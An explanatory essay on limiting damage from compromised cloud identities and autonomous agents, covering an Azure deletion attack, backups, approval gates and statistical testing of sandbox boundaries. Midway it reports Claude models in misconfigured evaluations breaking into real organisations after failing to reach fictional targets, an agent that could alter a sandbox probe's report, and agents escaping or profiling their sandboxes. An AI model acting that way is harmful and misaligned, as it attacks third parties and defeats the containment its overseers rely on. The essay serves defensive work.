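A 2026 attack on a company's account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, shows how much an attacker can destroy with ordinary permissions. Microsoft attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-3168. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the attacker used two machine identities belonging to applications. The attacker spent about 15 hours mapping the account with one, then used the other to attempt more than 150 deletions and credential thefts within 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted storage accounts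 were deleted. The attacker relied on roles the company had already assigned to that identity.

The burst averaged about one attempt every four seconds, which is slow for a program. A cap of five storage-account deletions an hour would have ended it within half a minute. The cap would have had to cover the whole account, because the attacker used four tokens for deletions and a separate cap on each would have allowed 20 deletions an hour.

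Locks on some resources and deletion protection on some storage blocked part of the attack. Attempts to delete databases failed only because the attacker's requests used an unsupported version of Azure's interface. The attacker also targeted backup and recovery systems, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*. Microsoft found that the secret for one of the identities had appeared in a public GitHub post, but couldn't confirm that the attacker got it there.

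LaPorte (2026) argues in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem* that least privilege limits what a compromised identity can reach, but that only independent safeguards can stop it from destroying what it can access. This is true of resources the application must be able to delete. If the application never needed to delete storage accounts, a narrower role would also have prevented those deletions.

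A lock is independent only if the identity that deletes the data can't remove the lock. In 2025, a different group, Storm-0501, gained administrators' rights in its attacks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the group deleted snapshots, restore points and backups, and tried to remove the locks and the policies that make stored data unchangeable. Microsoft notes that the group did this without traditional malware, so software that looks only for malicious programs would have detected little.

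It is safer to keep the backups in a separate account with its own administrators. The backup service can read the live data, but nothing in the live account has a credential for the backups. If an intruder has a 2% yearly chance of taking over the live account and an independent 1% chance of taking over the backup account, the chance of losing both is 0.02%. With one administrator for both accounts, it could be as high as 2%. The backup service still needs close protection against theft because it can read everything.

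The backup account should also keep each copy for a fixed period that nobody can shorten and that is longer than the company takes to notice damage. If an agent slowly corrupts records for 40 days before someone notices, and copies are kept for only 30 days, every remaining copy is damaged. Longer periods require more storage and make it harder to erase a customer's data on request. Jarmak adds that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if the theft of the credentials it depends on would also destroy the means of recovery. The credentials for restoring data therefore need to be outside the live account too.

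### Routine approvals and urgent repairs

Some actions cannot be undone by restoring a backup, such as a payment to a stranger or an email to every customer. Operators often require a person to approve these. The usual objections are that people who see many requests start approving them without reading them, and that a cap on automated actions will block an urgent repair.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call the first problem "approval fatigue" and recommend sorting actions before anyone sees them, based on whether each can be undone and how much damage it could do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones automatically, and a person decides the rest. A reviewer with 30 minutes a day for 400 requests can spend four and a half seconds on each, but if only ten need a person, each of those can get three minutes.

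The evidence on approval fatigue is thin. Huang and Zhou offer no measurements. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic's observation that users' attention declined is stronger evidence, but neither finding shows how many harmful actions people approved. Until someone measures that, operators should assume that approval will sometimes fail and keep the caps and backups in place.

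An approval step must also be able to block the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the action remains possible after a reviewer rejects it, from an effective gate, where the decision is connected to an enforcement point. Where possible, delaying an action's permanent effect can replace approval. If deleted records stay recoverable for 14 days, the agent can delete them without asking, and staff can reverse its mistakes during that time. This requires two more weeks of storage but frees reviewers to check payments and emails, which nobody can recall.

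The complaint about urgent repairs is justified if one cap covers everything. If an intruder has planted 500 forwarding rules in employees' mailboxes and the agent that removes them is limited to 20 deletions an hour, the clean-up would take 25 hours. An operator can prepare an override that requires a second person's approval, covers only this type of deletion, and expires after 500 deletions or one hour. Actions that restore things can also have a looser cap than those that remove them. AWS's new control, for example, limits only removals.

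Urgent repairs still need some limit, because people make them under pressure and often before they understand the fault. Knight's technicians removed the new code from all seven good servers. If they had removed it from one first and watched the orders, they would have broken one more server instead of seven. The agent cleaning the mailboxes could remove ten rules, wait a few minutes for complaints about missing mail, and then remove the other 490.

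## Testing the limits and keeping them true

Each limit described so far works only if someone set it up correctly and no one has undone it since. To check this, a tester compares three lists of connections for each autonomous system: those it should have, those the rules allow, and those that actually work. The first list is the allowlist, with a reason beside each entry. The second comes from the current settings of the firewalls, proxies and identity servers. The third comes from logs and trying the connections.

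### Intended, configured and actual connections

| Intended | Configured | Works | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A fault, such as an expired certificate or a second filter on the way |
| Yes | No | No | Someone forgot the rule, or the need has ended and the list is out of date |
| No | Yes | Yes | A leftover exception, or a rule that is too broad |
| No | Yes | No | Something else happens to block the connection, and may stop doing so |
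| Either | No | Yes | Traffic has a way around the enforcement point |

The last mismatch is the most urgent, because traffic that avoids the enforcement point may avoid all its other rules too.

Logs alone can't complete the third list, because they omit paths that nobody has used yet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was supposed to attack fictional companies from machines with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the machines did have access. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest break-ins dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the internet access until July 2026. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any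 of the six. Trying to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have exposed the mistake immediately.

Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### A test from inside the boundary

The tester should work from the system's own machine and use its own account, because an administrator's laptop may have different routes and permissions. For the delivery agent, the test has four parts:

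1. **Permitted connections must work.** The tester looks up a known order and checks the answer.
2. **Forbidden connections must fail.** The tester tries each destination by name and by address, over IPv4 and IPv6, with and without the proxy settings. A second machine that is allowed to connect confirms that the destination is running. Otherwise a failure may only mean that someone switched it off.
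3. **The log must contain every refusal.** The tester matches each attempt to an entry and measures how long an alert takes to reach a person.
4. **A revoked credential must stop working within a stated time.** The tester issues a spare credential, uses it, revokes it and keeps trying it.

The first part also matters for safety, because an agent that can't do its task may look for another way. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable. It also asks them to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) says that "Security controls need unit tests" and wants a similar check before any agent runs.

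Software can do much of this. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, for example, runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can access. An agent that starts the probe could alter the report, and ControlPlane acknowledges that the tool doesn't handle this. The tester should start the probe directly where possible, and also check from outside the sandbox. The tester's own internet server should receive no connections during the test, and the name server for its domain should receive no lookups.

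A test of connections also misses information already inside the boundary. Britain's AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of its research history, according to the institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments*.

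A credential can keep working for many minutes after it is deleted. In May 2026, PPC Land reported a test of Google's API keys by Joe Leon of Aikido, a security company. In each of ten trials, the researchers deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* gives a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23. Aikido found that Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds. A thief who copies 20 records a second would get 27,600 more records in 23 minutes, but 100 in five seconds. Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", so a company that needs faster revocation has to choose another type of credential.

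One refused request doesn't prove that a deleted key has stopped working. TechRadar reported that success rates for requests made after deletion were highly unpredictable. If one request in ten still succeeds, independently of the others, a tester needs to send 29 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester draws 300 forbidden connections at random and tries them, and all are blocked. If a share *q* of all forbidden connections were open, the chance of finding none of them would be (1 − *q*)^300. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% are open. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* tests with no open connections is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

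This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and stated that it applies when *n* is above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that it requires independent trials. Testing three hundred ports on one machine behind one firewall rule is closer to a single trial, so the tester has to choose connections to test from the full list of forbidden ones.

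The network of 1,000 machines in the section on segmentation needed 5,000 connections and had to refuse the other 994,000. If a test of 300 of those finds none open, almost 10,000 of them, or 1%, could still be open. Showing that fewer than ten are open would take about 300,000 tests with no successful connection, which is practical only for a program. If one of the 300 connections succeeds, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. After closing that connection, the tester should draw a new sample rather than count the other 299 as a clean one.

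An intruder or a determined agent also makes far more attempts than a tester who checks only a sample of connections. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents scanned roughly 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the intended one. Suppose one in a thousand forbidden connections is open. A tester who tried 300 at random would have a 26% chance of finding an open one, while an agent that tried 9,000 would almost certainly find one.

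Random sampling can miss the connections a capable adversary would choose. If 20 of the 994,000 forbidden connections lead to the payment system, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. The tester therefore has to try all 20, along with every link that graph analysis has identified on a path to another critical resource.

A skilled attacker may also find paths that nobody has listed. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. If the model fails to escape, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the probability of escape, because the attempts weren't a random sample. The result depends on how capable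 the model was and how hard it tried.

### Four measures and how people game them

Managers usually want a few numbers to track each month. Four are useful, but staff can improve each of them without making anything safer.

| Measure | Calculation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources in transitive reach | The invoice agent reaches 9 resources, and 6 after one cut | Move three databases onto one server and count them as one |
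| Share of granted connections used in 90 days | 26 used / 40 granted = 65% | Replace 40 narrow rules with one broad rule that is always in use |
| Paths to critical resources | 2 servers × 3 accounts that work on each = 6 paths | Stop classifying a resource as critical |
| Time to revoke | From the report of a leak to the last successful use, for example 4 + 23 = 27 minutes | Start the clock when someone clicks "delete" |

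A count of resources doesn't reflect their value, so it should be reported with the total possible loss. If the share of connections in use is low, someone should probably review the 14 unused ones, though a few may be for emergency tasks such as restoring a backup. A script that opens every connection once a quarter raises the share to 100% without removing any connections.

The number of paths can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. If all six paths go through one management server, a single cut at that server removes them all. Closing five of six separate paths achieves little if the remaining one is the easiest to use. The tester should therefore also report the fewest cuts that would separate the agent from the resource.

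The longest revocation time matters more than the median. The longest of ten trials is not a firm limit, because an eleventh under the same conditions has a one-in-eleven chance of taking longer. The result can also be too low if a team tests only its fastest type of credential.

Someone who doesn't run the system should choose the sample and define the measures. Odian (2020) came across a test report for a company that handles payment cards in which the testers had relied on the company's own risk assessment to make assumptions about whether some boundaries needed testing.

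### A scale for agent sandboxes

A buyer who can't test every product might prefer a published grade. George Fahmy, a software developer, proposed a scale in 2026. Fahmy, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers: computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. For the network layer, the scores mean roughly this:

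| Score | Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent can open any connection |
| 1 | Cooperative | Proxy settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Enforced by separate software | A proxy that receives all traffic, whatever the program's settings |
| 3 | Enforced by the operating system's core | A filter that nobody can loosen during the session |
| 4 | Structural | No network device exists inside the sandbox |

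A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely the operator can adjust the limit. Fixed rules then convert the strength scores into ratings of protection against particular threats. A product fully addresses data theft if its strength is at least 2 for each of files, network and credentials. Claude Code scores 3, 3 and 1, so its protection is partial. Fahmy suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Adding nono, a local sandbox that scores 3 for credentials, would raise the combined rating to full. That rating is accurate only if both products cover the same programs and work together.

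The distinction between cooperative and structural limits is the most useful part of the scale. It explains why a strong virtual machine with open network access and readable passwords gives, in Fahmy's words, "a false sense of security". The grades deserve less trust, because *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, bases them on what a product can do when configured, even if the feature is off by default. Claude Code's network score of 3 therefore describes a sandbox that many users have never turned on. The network score also doesn't cover what a permitted intermediary can reach.

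Nobody appears to have validated the scale independently. Fahmy labels version 1.0 as pending community review, and the chief executive of the software company Coder notes in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that nearly all of the grades come from documentation. The executive also tried to grade the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Its network boundary looked like a 2 to him, which is high enough to pass the network part of the data-theft rule. He found that the scale doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person. Fahmy may also have a conflict of interest, because he grades and recommends a Stakpak product in the taxonomy and lists a Stakpak agent among his projects on his website.

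The project provides a test program, ast-probe, that measures the layers from inside a sandbox and can replace grades based on documentation. Its results also need interpretation, because it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox and may misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected programs. Proper validation would require outsiders to run it on all 26 products, several people to grade each product separately, and a check of whether products with higher scores resist more escape attempts. Until then, buyers can use the seven layers as a list of questions for a vendor, but shouldn't treat any score as a pass mark.

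### How limits decay

A boundary that passes every test in January may have gaps by June, even if nobody has attacked it. For example, when a tool server adds a function, the agent's reach grows without any change to the firewall. The operator should therefore compare the server's current tools with an approved list each time the agent starts.

Temporary exceptions also build up. If staff open four a month and forget to close one in ten, about 14 will still be open after three years. Exceptions that delete themselves on their end date don't rely on staff remembering to close them.

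Forgotten accounts last longest because nothing fails while they exist. Disabling an account is safer than deleting it because staff can restore it within minutes if a yearly job turns out to need it. Anthropic's security work in 2026 included cutting the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and retiring old configurations and shared services.

The payment card industry requires companies that use network boundaries to isolate card data to test those boundaries at least every 12 months and after any change to them, according to WithPCI's copy of the standard, *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) gives a six-month interval for service providers. The tests must cover every boundary control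 in use, and the tester must be organisationally independent.

Testing only on a fixed schedule is too slow for a network that changes often. If staff make 20 changes a month and each has a 0.5% chance of opening a forbidden path, there is a 45% chance that at least one such path has opened after six months. With a test every six months, a path that opens at a random time stays open for an average of three months before the next test. A short automated test after each change would find most of these paths the same day.

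| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A tool is new or has a new version | Everything its server can reach, and the limits on its arguments |
| Someone edits a firewall, proxy or route | A new random sample, and every path to a critical resource |
| A credential is new or has wider rights | The actions it should not allow, and the time to revoke it |
| A permitted service gets new connections | What the agent can reach through that service |
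| The agent gets a more capable model | A supervised escape attempt |
| An employee leaves or a project ends | The accounts and exceptions that belonged to them |
| A supplier starts running part of the system | The whole test, inside the supplier's environment |

A failed test also needs an automatic consequence. If the check before a run finds that the delivery agent can open an outside website, the agent should not start, even if this delays the day's replies to customers. If the test only produces a report, the path stays open until someone reads it.
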